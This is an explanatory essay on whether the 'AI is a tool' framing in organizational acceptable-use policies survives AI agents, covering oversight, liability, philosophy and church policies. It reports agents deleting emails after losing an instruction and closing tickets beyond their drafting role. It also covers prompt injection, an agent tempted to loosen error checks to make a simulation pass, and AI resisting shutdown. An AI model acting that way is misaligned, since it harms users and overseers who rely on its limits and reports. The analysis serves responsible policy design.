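# Does the "Mere Tool" Framing in Organizational AI Policies Hold Up Once AI Agents Act?

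## What tool policies assume and how AI agents differ

Many churches, universities, hospitals and firms now have an acceptable-use policy for artificial intelligence, which sets out in writing how their members may use it. Many of these policies treat AI as a tool, meaning that the person using it decides its purpose, checks its output and answers for the result. This tool framing suits a chatbot that only returns text, but it suits an AI agent less well. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts in other systems along the way, for instance by sending messages or changing files.

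For example, an employee may need to tell customers that their deliveries will arrive late. With a chatbot, the employee asks for a draft, reads and corrects it, chooses the recipients and sends it. With an agent, the employee types a single instruction to notify the affected customers and update the records. The agent then searches the mailbox, picks the recipients, sends the messages and changes the entries in the customer database. If the draft has a wrong date, the chatbot's version goes first to the employee, whose job is to catch the error, but the agent's version goes straight to every customer on the list, and the employee may learn of the error from their replies.

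### The four parts of the tool framing

The word "tool" carries several separate commitments.

| Part | What it holds | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status claim | AI has no moral or legal standing, and nobody can hold the AI itself responsible | A law that gave AI systems duties of their own, or a sound argument that they meet the conditions for moral responsibility |
| Neutrality claim | Good or harm comes from how people use AI, not from how its makers designed it | Harm that follows from a design choice although the user took care |
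| Attribution rule | Whoever uses or authorizes the AI answers for what it does | Users who had no say over what the AI could do, or a law that places the burden elsewhere |
| Review assumption | A person can check AI output before it has any effect | Actions that take effect first |

The status and neutrality claims have an old philosophical basis. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that philosophers have traditionally treated tools as value-neutral and held that anything morally responsible must act without coercion and understand its intentions and their consequences, neither of which a hammer does. The paper raises a doubt about agents that select their own targets in security testing, since selection somewhat resembles freedom. But selecting a target falls far short of understanding what an attack would mean for the target's owner, so the status claim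 still holds.

The neutrality claim is more open to challenge. Legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent built elsewhere may have a very different tolerance for risk from its user's, and that the user cannot easily detect or correct the difference. The agent can therefore take risks that a careful employee would avoid.

The attribution rule is a rule an organization can adopt, not a description of agents, so facts about agents can't refute it. They can make it unfair or hard to apply, though. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), on workers' experience of workplace AI, notes that the person interacting with an AI system is not always the one who chose its level of autonomy, gains from it or bears institutional responsibility for the consequences. It can also be unclear who counts as the "user". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*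 (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so if one agent hands work to another and the second does damage, the second agent's immediate "user" is a piece of software.

The remaining assumption, that a person reviews the output, is a factual matter and can be true in one office and false in the next. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), an organization that treats AI as a powerful tool takes for granted that its functions are reliable and that staff need no routines to make up for its imperfections. An organization whose AI policy requires checking, by contrast, does not expect reliable output, so a person's check has to provide the confidence that reliability provides for a calculator. Without that check, the user is still responsible for the output of an unreliable tool.

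Each of these parts can be wrong independently of the others. A hospital's lawyers may be right that software has no legal standing, but the hospital's scheduling agent may still cancel an appointment before a nurse sees the change. The review assumption still holds if an agent can only write drafts, even if its maker designed it badly. Someone who insists that AI is only a tool may be defending just the status claim, which settles very little about approvals or access.

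*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes the strict tool framing as a reflexive retreat to a familiar category that keeps lines of human authority clear. It objects that this framing implies the organization needs no fundamental rethinking. The objection has some merit, but a manager can refuse to call an agent a colleague and still redesign who approves what.

### How an agent works

At the center of most current agents is a language model, the same kind of system that powers a chatbot. Around it sits ordinary software that connects it to other systems. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the agent a "wrapper" for this reason. (Engineers call the connected systems "tools", so in their vocabulary the agent is the thing that uses tools.) In the delivery example the process runs roughly like this:

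1. The employee states a goal.
2. The model produces a plan: find the affected orders, find the customers, write to them, update the database.
3. The model outputs a request to another system, such as a mailbox search, and the surrounding software carries it out.
4. The search results come back to the model as text.
5. The model produces the next request in light of those results, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

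The employee chose only the goal. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The agent chooses the means and can change them as new information comes in. It can also recruit other AI systems and make payments. Because each step starts from the previous result, a wrong list from the customer search leads to a batch of wrong emails even if the agent makes no new error.

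The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses meeting scheduling to illustrate degrees of autonomy. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the next, it drafts an invitation for a person to approve. At the third, it books the meeting on a general instruction, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the highest, it monitors everyone's calendars and reschedules within set limits, referring only exceptions to a person. The review assumption holds only at the lower two levels, though a policy could call all four an "AI scheduling tool".

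Much of the practical risk comes from an agent's access. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns that agents often inherit the permissions of the person who starts them, so an agent may be able to open any folder that the employee's account can open. Employees usually have access to far more than they use in a day. Habit, tact and lack of time keep them out of the rest, but an agent working through the same account has none of those restraints. Logs may also list the agent's actions under the employee's name, even if the employee never saw them. An agentic browser, in which an agent can click, type and submit forms for the user, extends the problem to any site where the user has logged in.

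Some actions cannot be undone. A mistake in a draft takes a minute to fix, but a sent email cannot be taken back, and a deleted file may have no copy. An agent can also act when its user thinks it is only drafting. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, an agent is designed only to sort service requests and draft replies. However, certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved, so during a busy period the agent closes cases and some clients get incomplete service. The guide's remedy is to use technical controls that prevent the agent from sending final replies or changing a ticket's status, and that pause it automatically if it tries to close a ticket.

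An agent may also follow commands planted in the material it reads, because the user's instructions and the contents of a web page or attachment all reach the model as text. Planting such commands is called prompt injection, and it lets an outsider without an account or password influence what happens under an employee's name. The Canadian advice to treat outside text as data to analyze and never as instructions to follow is sound, but designers cannot yet rely on a model to separate the two every time. Prompt injection is an awkward case for the attribution rule because the employee authorized the agent but not the act.

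### Forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts within limits while a person monitors it or reviews its actions afterward. Only the first arrangement preserves the review assumption. The second relies on someone noticing problems in time to fix them, which works for a mistaken calendar entry but not for a leaked medical record.

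The Canadian guide calls for a confirmation step whenever an agent's action would change the state of a system (sending, publishing, approving, spending, updating records), unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. The Australian Government's agentic addendum to its AI technical standard gives the human-on-the-loop model as an example of suitable oversight. Neither arrangement guarantees that the person overseeing the agent will stay attentive. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will come to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions even when the system only advises. Having to approve too many actions can also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention.

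Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An agent that can only read the order list and write to a drafts folder cannot email the wrong customers, whether or not anyone is watching. A written instruction doesn't provide that assurance. The University of Central Florida (UCF) describes a 2026 case in which a security engineer told an agent to ask before deleting each email, but the agent lost that instruction while simplifying the task and deleted the messages anyway. Withholding permission to delete would have prevented this, because that limit doesn't depend on how a model interprets an instruction.

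### Cause, blame, liability and discipline

Suppose the delivery agent attaches a confidential price list to its messages. The question "Who is responsible?" then has at least four meanings, and the answer may be a different person depending on which is meant.

The causal question is what contributed to the event. The employee's vague instruction did, and so did the administrator who connected the whole mailbox, the vendor who made sending without confirmation the default, and the agent's selection of a file. Listing the agent as a cause implies nothing about its standing, since a fallen branch can also cause a car accident.

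Blame is a moral judgment that ordinarily requires a person to have had some control over what happened and some way of knowing it might happen. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody had enough control or knowledge to be blamed. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame falls on a person who had little control over the system.

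The law decides who is liable, meaning who must pay compensation or bear a penalty. Liability often falls on an organization, and it need not match who is to blame. Reed and colleagues argue that treating an agent as a machine or a human representative chosen by the user would not make the user's legal responsibility absolute, because responsibility for either depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took.

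Employers decide on discipline, so a firm can reprimand someone for running an unapproved agent even if the agent did its work perfectly and harmed no one.

When a policy says "users remain responsible" without specifying the kind of responsibility, readers can mistake a legal claim for a workplace rule. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents an open detector for AI agents that employees run without approval, along with a default notice that appears on the employee's screen. An early version of the notice told users that they remained responsible for any action an agent took on their computer. The designers removed this sentence, a legal claim that had passed for a workplace rule, because it might misstate the law in some countries. In France, they note, an employee's liability toward the employer is limited, and the employer answers to third parties for what its employees do. The notice still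 tells employees to use only approved tools, never to give confidential data to any other tool, and to ask IT Security when in doubt. Employees who ignore these rules may still face discipline.

### How long a task agents can complete

The review assumption is also harder to sustain because an agent can finish so much work between one human check and the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task length, the time horizon. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines a 50% time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In a news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth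 of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The working week here is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, in its first answer to common questions, that this does not measure how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This arguably makes supervision harder, because an agent can produce a week's worth of expert output in much less than a week, and about half of its attempts fail on tasks at its 50% horizon. The failures are also uneven across tasks. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and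 had mixed results on the rest. A manager who has seen an agent succeed repeatedly at one task has therefore learned rather little about whether it will succeed at a similar one.

The exact number should be treated with caution. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's method in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. Faisal also describes a test of judgment in which models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the results good enough.

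METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Picking the right customers out of an untidy mailbox is a different kind of work. The time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within the access its user meant to give it, or whether a person could have checked the work in time.

### What each kind of evidence can show

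Those last two points need other kinds of evidence. An adopted policy shows what an organization requires of its members, while a template or draft shows only what somebody recommends, and neither shows whether anyone complies. A single well-documented incident is enough to establish that something can happen, but incidents don't give a rate, because nobody counts the uneventful runs and the strangest failures get the most coverage. To learn whether a warning, an approval screen or the word "tool" changes how people behave, researchers have to vary that one thing and hold the rest steady, usually in a setting simpler than a real workplace. Usage data come from real work and record what people do, such as how often they let an agent proceed without asking, but seldom why they do it. A user who approves everything may have good grounds for trust, or may have stopped reading.

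## Who answers for an agent: philosophical and legal arguments

The attribution rule follows a practice older than AI, that of holding whoever runs a machine responsible for the results, on the assumption that this person knows roughly what it will do. Philosophers have argued for two decades about who, if anyone, is responsible when that assumption fails. Courts and legislatures mostly have to decide the narrower question of which organization pays.

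### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands over control of a machine by supplying an operating manual that describes how it behaves in normal use. Whoever then runs the machine as the manual directs accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. If a candle burns the house down despite the user's care, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

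Matthias then turns to machines for which no manual could do this job. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them (the control condition).
2. Some machines change their own rules of behavior while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
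3. Some of the harm these machines cause is therefore harm that no person could have predicted or prevented.
4. For that harm, there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

The conclusion also needs a premise that Matthias leaves mostly unstated, that the machine can't be held responsible either. That premise is the status claim. An organization that insists AI has no moral standing has therefore already accepted part of the case against its other claim, that some person always answers for the AI.

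In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can argue that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Better engineering can't remove every such mistake, because the system learns by making mistakes.

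Matthias rejects the remedy of having an expert check the machine's work in the case of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. If every machine could have its own expert, he argues, nobody would need the machine. The review assumption has a milder version of the same problem, since an agent whose every step needs checking saves its user little time.

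The argument doesn't fit today's agents exactly. The language model inside the delivery agent usually doesn't change between vendor updates, so the agent isn't rewriting itself as the elevator does. Its behavior is still hard to predict, because it chooses how to carry out its task and what it reads along the way can change what it does. Matthias also points out that a software agent acts out of its maker's sight, so people may learn of a fault only much later, and this fits today's agents better. If the second premise is rewritten to cover unpredictability in general, most of the argument still applies.

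Matthias's argument is weakest in its treatment of risk. He allows that a manufacturer may know how often its elevators fail, but dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee what will happen on any particular ride. Yet people often blame each other for taking known risks. They blame a drunk driver, for example, even though the driver couldn't have known whom the car would hit.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

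Himmelreich (2019) builds a reply on this point in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. In the paper's example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets. The drone misidentifies soldiers who are trying to surrender and bombs them. The commander does not control that particular bombing. But Himmelreich counts a person as controlling an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it would occur whenever the person gave a certain order and would not occur without the order. By that test, the commander does control whether the soldiers face a risk of wrongful attack, because sending the drone creates the risk and keeping it on the ground would avoid it.

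The reply works well for most workplace agents. A manager at the delivery firm can know that an agent with access to the whole mailbox, and permission to send without asking, may send out something confidential, though not that it will send the price list to one particular customer. Reed and colleagues similarly concede that users may foresee general categories of risk even where particular outputs are hard to predict.

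Himmelreich's claim addresses the control condition and sets the knowledge condition aside. It covers only people who had a real choice about whether to deploy the agent, which may exclude an employee whose firm requires everyone to use it. Responsibility in Himmelreich's sense can mean owing people an explanation, and perhaps an apology, rather than deserving blame.

Other philosophers also base responsibility on the decision to deploy. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases involving autonomous weapons, some person is plainly responsible for the deployment decision and for everything that follows from it. Porter, in a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems, assigns responsibility to the people who chose to delegate, even though they later lost control of the system and no longer knew what it was doing. Porter distinguishes this from blame, which those people deserve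 if their purpose did not morally justify the delegation. Königs goes further, trying to dispel the worry about responsibility gaps and putting the burden on pessimists to prove that it is serious.

If these replies succeed, responsibility lies with an earlier decision, often made by someone other than the user. The employee who typed the instruction may have decided very little, while someone in IT or senior management chose the product and its permissions. In that case, a policy that assigns all responsibility to "the user" assigns it to the wrong person, even if no responsibility gap exists.

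### Assigning responsibility by role

Another way to close the gap is to divide responsibility among the parties in advance. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* does this with Promise Theory, a framework for systems of independent parts. Its basic rule is that nobody can make promises on behalf of anyone else. Whoever receives something chooses whether to accept it, and so is responsible for acting on it. The language model's provider is responsible for responding to a prompt. The business that built the agent is responsible for acting on the response, since the agent's software could have rejected it. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain.

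This gives investigators a useful list of decisions to examine. It is less convincing as a guide to fairness, because it pushes responsibility toward the last person in the chain, who may understand the system least. The paper notes that terms and conditions can transfer the duty of safe use to people who agreed to them long ago with little thought. Although agreeing to terms is a choice, it gives people little knowledge or control.

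Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organization using the AI would remain primarily responsible, and developers and integrators would answer for the risks they shaped. This test is fairer but much harder to apply. Developers know their model's weaknesses and customers know how they use it, but commercial confidentiality keeps each from learning what the other knows. Some failures also arise only from the way several reasonable choices interact.

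### When "the user is responsible" creates a moral crumple zone

Unlike the responsibility gap, which is a worry about too little blame, the moral crumple zone is a worry about blame falling on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the name from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers who work in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

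Elish developed the idea from high-profile accidents and the press coverage of them. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the public account focused on pilot error. An earlier abstract, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, from the University of Miami School of Law, criticizes the reassuring phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting that human judgment can always override the machine. In practice, sharing control is more complicated, especially when people have to decide who is accountable.

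A policy that makes the user responsible can create a moral crumple zone when the user has little control over the agent. Suppose two employees at the delivery firm each use an agent to write to customers, and both agents attach the confidential price list. One employee installed an unapproved agent, connected the entire mailbox and switched off the confirmation screen. The other used the agent the firm supplied, with settings that an administrator had chosen and employees couldn't change. The policy holds both employees responsible. That is fair to the first, but the second controlled almost nothing and takes the blame while the administrator and the vendor avoid scrutiny.

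So the sentence creates a crumple zone only if managers treat it as the end of the investigation. Managers can reasonably hold the second employee responsible for reporting a mistake and helping to fix it, because that requires no control over what the agent did, but they can't reasonably blame the employee for the mistake itself.

Cases in between are harder. Suppose the second employee had clicked "approve" on a screen that listed the attachment by file name, and it was their fortieth approval of the morning. That employee had some control and could have known. How much blame they deserve depends on whether the firm gave staff the time and information to check properly, and a general policy sentence can't settle that in advance.

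### Why liability may come too late

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that making the organization, rather than the individual user, pay for the harm its agents do is necessary but not enough. In the paper's example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening an error tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either step would hide evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could damage their career, but the agent has no career, so nothing comparable restrains it when it selects the action.

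DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. The consequences reach the agent only indirectly, when the organization pays and then changes its controls. Deciding who pays after a failure does not by itself prevent a bad action, so the organization has to limit the agent's authority beforehand, for instance by confining it to a test area, keeping its changes reversible and requiring approval from a process other than the one that proposed the action.

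DeBardeleben considers the objection that nobody tries to hold autopilots or medical devices accountable, and that holding firms responsible for them has worked well enough. The paper grants most of this. It is a little strong to say that liability comes too late, because fear of a lawsuit affects an organization before anything goes wrong. Liability does come too late if the organization hasn't responded to it by limiting what the agent can do. A firm that responds to legal risk by writing "users are responsible" into its policy has shifted some of the worry to its staff without putting any new limits on the agent.

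Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining regulation. Regulators assume that an organization can foresee the risks of its activities, put controls in place and explain any failure. Autonomous AI makes all three harder, and the usual response of reviewing the AI's decisions afterward does little when reviewers can't find out why it acted. Closer monitoring can even count against an organization, since it produces evidence that the organization knew of a problem. Reed and colleagues conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that the organization has to use technical means to restrict what the agent can do.

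That recommendation shows that the loss of control is only partial, because an organization still controls which systems an agent can reach even if it does not control which steps the agent takes.

A more radical proposal is to make some AI systems themselves answerable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as it finds useful. It cites maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court might likewise seize the operating funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship or the agent is conscious. The proposal makes most sense for agents with no identifiable owner, whereas a hospital's scheduling agent has one. DeBardeleben warns that an AI system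 given a stake in its own future might hide its defects or resist being shut down in order to keep its authority.

### Electronic agents in US contract law

American law has had rules for "electronic agents" for a quarter of a century. The two most important statutes are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, and the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), a federal law from 2000. Both define an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to a record without human review, the same condition that causes so much trouble for AI policies.

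Under section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who employs it, and say that the employer of a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. In the same comments, the drafters recognized that this view might not last, because artificial intelligence could one day let programs act autonomously and not just automatically. They left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

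Organizations now cite these laws to support their own rules. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, assume that users are accountable for their agents, partly on the basis of UETA, and quote a passage that they attribute to it. The passage actually comes from E-SIGN (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h)). Its reference to "interstate or foreign commerce" is a sign of this, since federal statutes use that language.

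The mistaken label matters less than what the passage does. It bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not settle when an action is attributable, or to whom, so anyone who cites it to prove that users answer for their agents is assuming the conclusion.

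UETA would have given Wharton better support. Its section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. But this doesn't settle whose agent it was. When an employee uses an agent to order laboratory supplies for a university, the contract normally binds the university. Because the rule covers contracts and records, it also has little bearing on a deleted folder or a leaked file, and none on whether an employee deserves a reprimand.

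Section 9 also allows people to prove authorship in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A login is weaker evidence of authorship once agents share the account. The agent detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* has this problem with its own notice. When an employee accepts the notice, the system logs the acceptance under the employee's identity, but any program running under that account could write the same entry. The log therefore shows that some code ran under the employee's account, but not that the employee read the notice.

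A United Nations model law on automated contracting includes a limit that the American texts lack. Reed and colleagues note that the law makes the user of a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realized, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

### The defense that the AI acted on its own

The best-known case outside contract law is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It told Moffatt, wrongly, that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity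 responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision supports the status claim, and supports the attribution rule as applied to an organization. Nobody suggested that an individual Air Canada employee should pay. The decision's reach is modest because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and because the chatbot only gave information.

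California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars this defense. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They therefore can't avoid liability by appealing to the responsibility gap, but the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, the fault of others and whether the harm was foreseeable, so they can still use Matthias's knowledge condition in the form of foreseeability. The law also doesn't specify which party is liable among the company that built an agent, the firm that deployed it and the employee who ran it.

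European data protection authorities had already taken a similar line. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minority groups as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and the Dutch regulator dismissed the argument because deploying such a system and using its output carries responsibility. Reed and colleagues add that data protection duties look absolute as written, but regulators tend to go easier on organizations that followed official guidance, so the standard in practice is closer to thorough diligence.

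### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the deployer before any harm occurs. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure the input data it controls are suitable. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use. Reed and colleagues describe this last duty as absolute, and most of the others as duties of care, which an organization can meet even if harm follows.

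The requirement about authority and support is the most relevant to fair blame because it makes the organization responsible for the conditions under which a person oversees the system. An employer that names an overseer but gives that person no power to stop the system has failed in its own duty, regardless of what the overseer noticed.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation adopted that July postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, many office agents will remain outside Article 26, because tasks such as writing to customers about late deliveries are not high-risk uses. There is also some doubt about whether the duties cover unapproved agents. *Detecting Shadow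 AI* expressly avoids claiming that an employer is the deployer of a tool that an employee uses without authorization.

### Whether a user's permission is enough

The attribution rule assumes that a user can authorize an agent's actions. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tests how far that authority extends. Perplexity makes Comet, an agentic browser that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer-access laws, alleging that Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop and that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a customer has the same permission as the customer.

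In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month. The injunction reflected only a judgment about who was likely to win and did not decide the case.

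On the judge's reasoning, a person can have the right to use an account and still be unable to pass that right on to an agent. An employee who sends an agentic browser into a supplier's website could then be authorizing something the supplier has forbidden. The defendant was the company that made the agent, not any of its users, so the case leaves open what liability those users might have.

### The employer, the employee and the outsider

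When an AI agent harms a customer, the customer's claim is separate from any claim the employer has against its own employee. In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable to outsiders for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Prohibiting a method doesn't always protect the employer, since courts have long held employers liable for work that an employee did in a prohibited way. The customer may be able to sue the employee as well, but the employer is usually better able to pay.

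Other rules determine whether the employer can then recover the money from the employee, and they often protect the employee. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. French courts generally make employees compensate their employer only for gross misconduct, which requires an intention to harm, so a hurried instruction to an agent would not qualify.

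*Detecting Shadow AI* dropped the sentence about users remaining responsible from its notice because of French limits of this kind. The notice now asks employees to confirm that they have read and understood the acceptable-use policy, and the paper wants each organization's lawyers to check the text before use. In its discussion of data protection, the paper adds that an employee's consent is rarely free, so it treats the confirmation as a record that the employee received information. Much the same objection to consent would apply if an employer asked staff to accept liability by ticking a box.

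Discipline remains possible, within the limits of employment law, even where the employer could never recover the cost of the damage.

### Where the attribution rule stands

The attribution rule holds up well when applied to organizations. The Canadian tribunal, the Californian legislature and the Dutch regulator all refused to let a defendant shift responsibility to the AI, and none needed to settle the philosophical dispute first. An organization can also require its staff to supervise agents, report mistakes and stay within approved uses.

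The rule is much weaker as a claim that an individual employee is personally liable. Contract law tends to bind the employer, employment law often protects the employee, and liability varies by country. A policy that needs to make a legal claim should specify who owes what to whom. If it only sets a workplace rule, it can omit the word "responsible".

Who can fairly be blamed is still an open question. The philosophical replies to Matthias show that someone can usually be blamed for a careless decision to deploy, but not that this person is the user. They also don't settle how much an employee must know before an approval counts as a real decision, or how to divide the blame when a vendor's default, an administrator's settings and a vague instruction all contributed. To work that out, an employer needs to know who chose the agent, who set its permissions, and what the employee could see and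 stop at the time, not just whose name is on the account.

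## Policy texts and review practice at churches

Most church documents on AI are either statements of belief about what AI is or working rules about who may use it and who checks the result. Several of the statements of belief reject the idea that AI is just a tool, mainly because they object to the claim that AI is neutral rather than because they anticipate agents.

### What churches mean by "not just a tool"

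In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), Leo XIV writes that technology "is not simply a tool". He argues that every technical tool embodies choices in what it measures, ignores and optimizes, and in how it classifies people. A system can therefore wrong someone even if its user means well, so people have to examine its design as well as its use. If a parish used software that ranked requests for aid by how soon each applicant was likely to find work, people too ill to work would rank last, however kindly the parish secretary treated them.

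Leo agrees with ordinary acceptable-use policies about the status of AI. He writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, do not judge good and evil, and do not bear responsibility for consequences.

Southern Baptists hold the same pair of views. Delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* in June 2023. It describes AI tools as "designed with distinct values and purposes in mind" and human beings as the only moral agents who answer for them. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), the work of Southern Baptist pastors, professors and officials, calls technology a tool but adds that all tools promote the values of their creators. It says AI tools are neither "morally neutral" nor "moral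 subjects".

Separating the two claims also resolves an apparent contradiction in Catholic teaching. Catholic Charities USA's *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool*, an ethics guide for the charity's local agencies, summarizes a message Leo issued in January 2026. One of the goals it lists is for users to treat AI systems "as tools – and nothing more". Four months later, Leo wrote in the encyclical that technology is not simply a tool. In January he was warning people against mistaking a chatbot for a friend, which concerns AI's status, and in the encyclical against ignoring AI's design.

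Latter-day Saint leaders have come closer to accepting the neutrality claim. According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, the apostle David A. Bednar told students in January 2024 that AI can be good or bad depending on how people use it. But another apostle, Gerrit W. Gong, gave AI's makers part of the responsibility for whether it is good. Deseret News reports that he told a summit in Athens in May 2026 that AI will fall short of its potential "until we make it as morally good as we make it powerful".

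The documents differ more on who is responsible for AI. The Brentwood Statement makes ministers responsible "before God and others" for how they use it, while the 2023 resolution extends human responsibility to development as well as use. Leo wants responsibility defined at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions, so that someone identifiable has to justify a decision and repair any harm. A policy that makes only the user responsible falls short of that standard. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Gong issued to employees in March 2024, places the duties under "Accountability" on the Church.

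The Brentwood Statement tells ministers to verify all information they gather from AI, because these systems routinely make mistakes. This rule applies to reading AI's answers and doesn't cover its actions. Leo comes closer to addressing agents when he warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit or public services to automated systems. But he is concerned there about machines that judge people without mercy, and that concern barely applies to an agent that emails the wrong family.

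These texts also differ in how binding they are. The Christian Post (2023) explains that Southern Baptist resolutions do not bind any individual or entity. The Brentwood Statement was meant to start conversations in churches. The Latter-day Saint principles apply to the Church's whole workforce.

### Who must review what

A church that wants working rules can start from a template. The Missouri Baptist Convention's *Example Church Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Policy* is short and has blanks for the church's name. Church Law & Tax's *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Church* (2026) is longer. Its co-publisher, Gloo, is a technology company whose products are among the template's examples of AI tools.

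Some Catholic dioceses issue their own AI rules. The Archdiocese of Seattle's *Archdiocesan AI Policy* (2026) covers parishes and schools. The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI* is part of an administrative handbook and applies to everyone who works, volunteers or ministers in the archdiocese.

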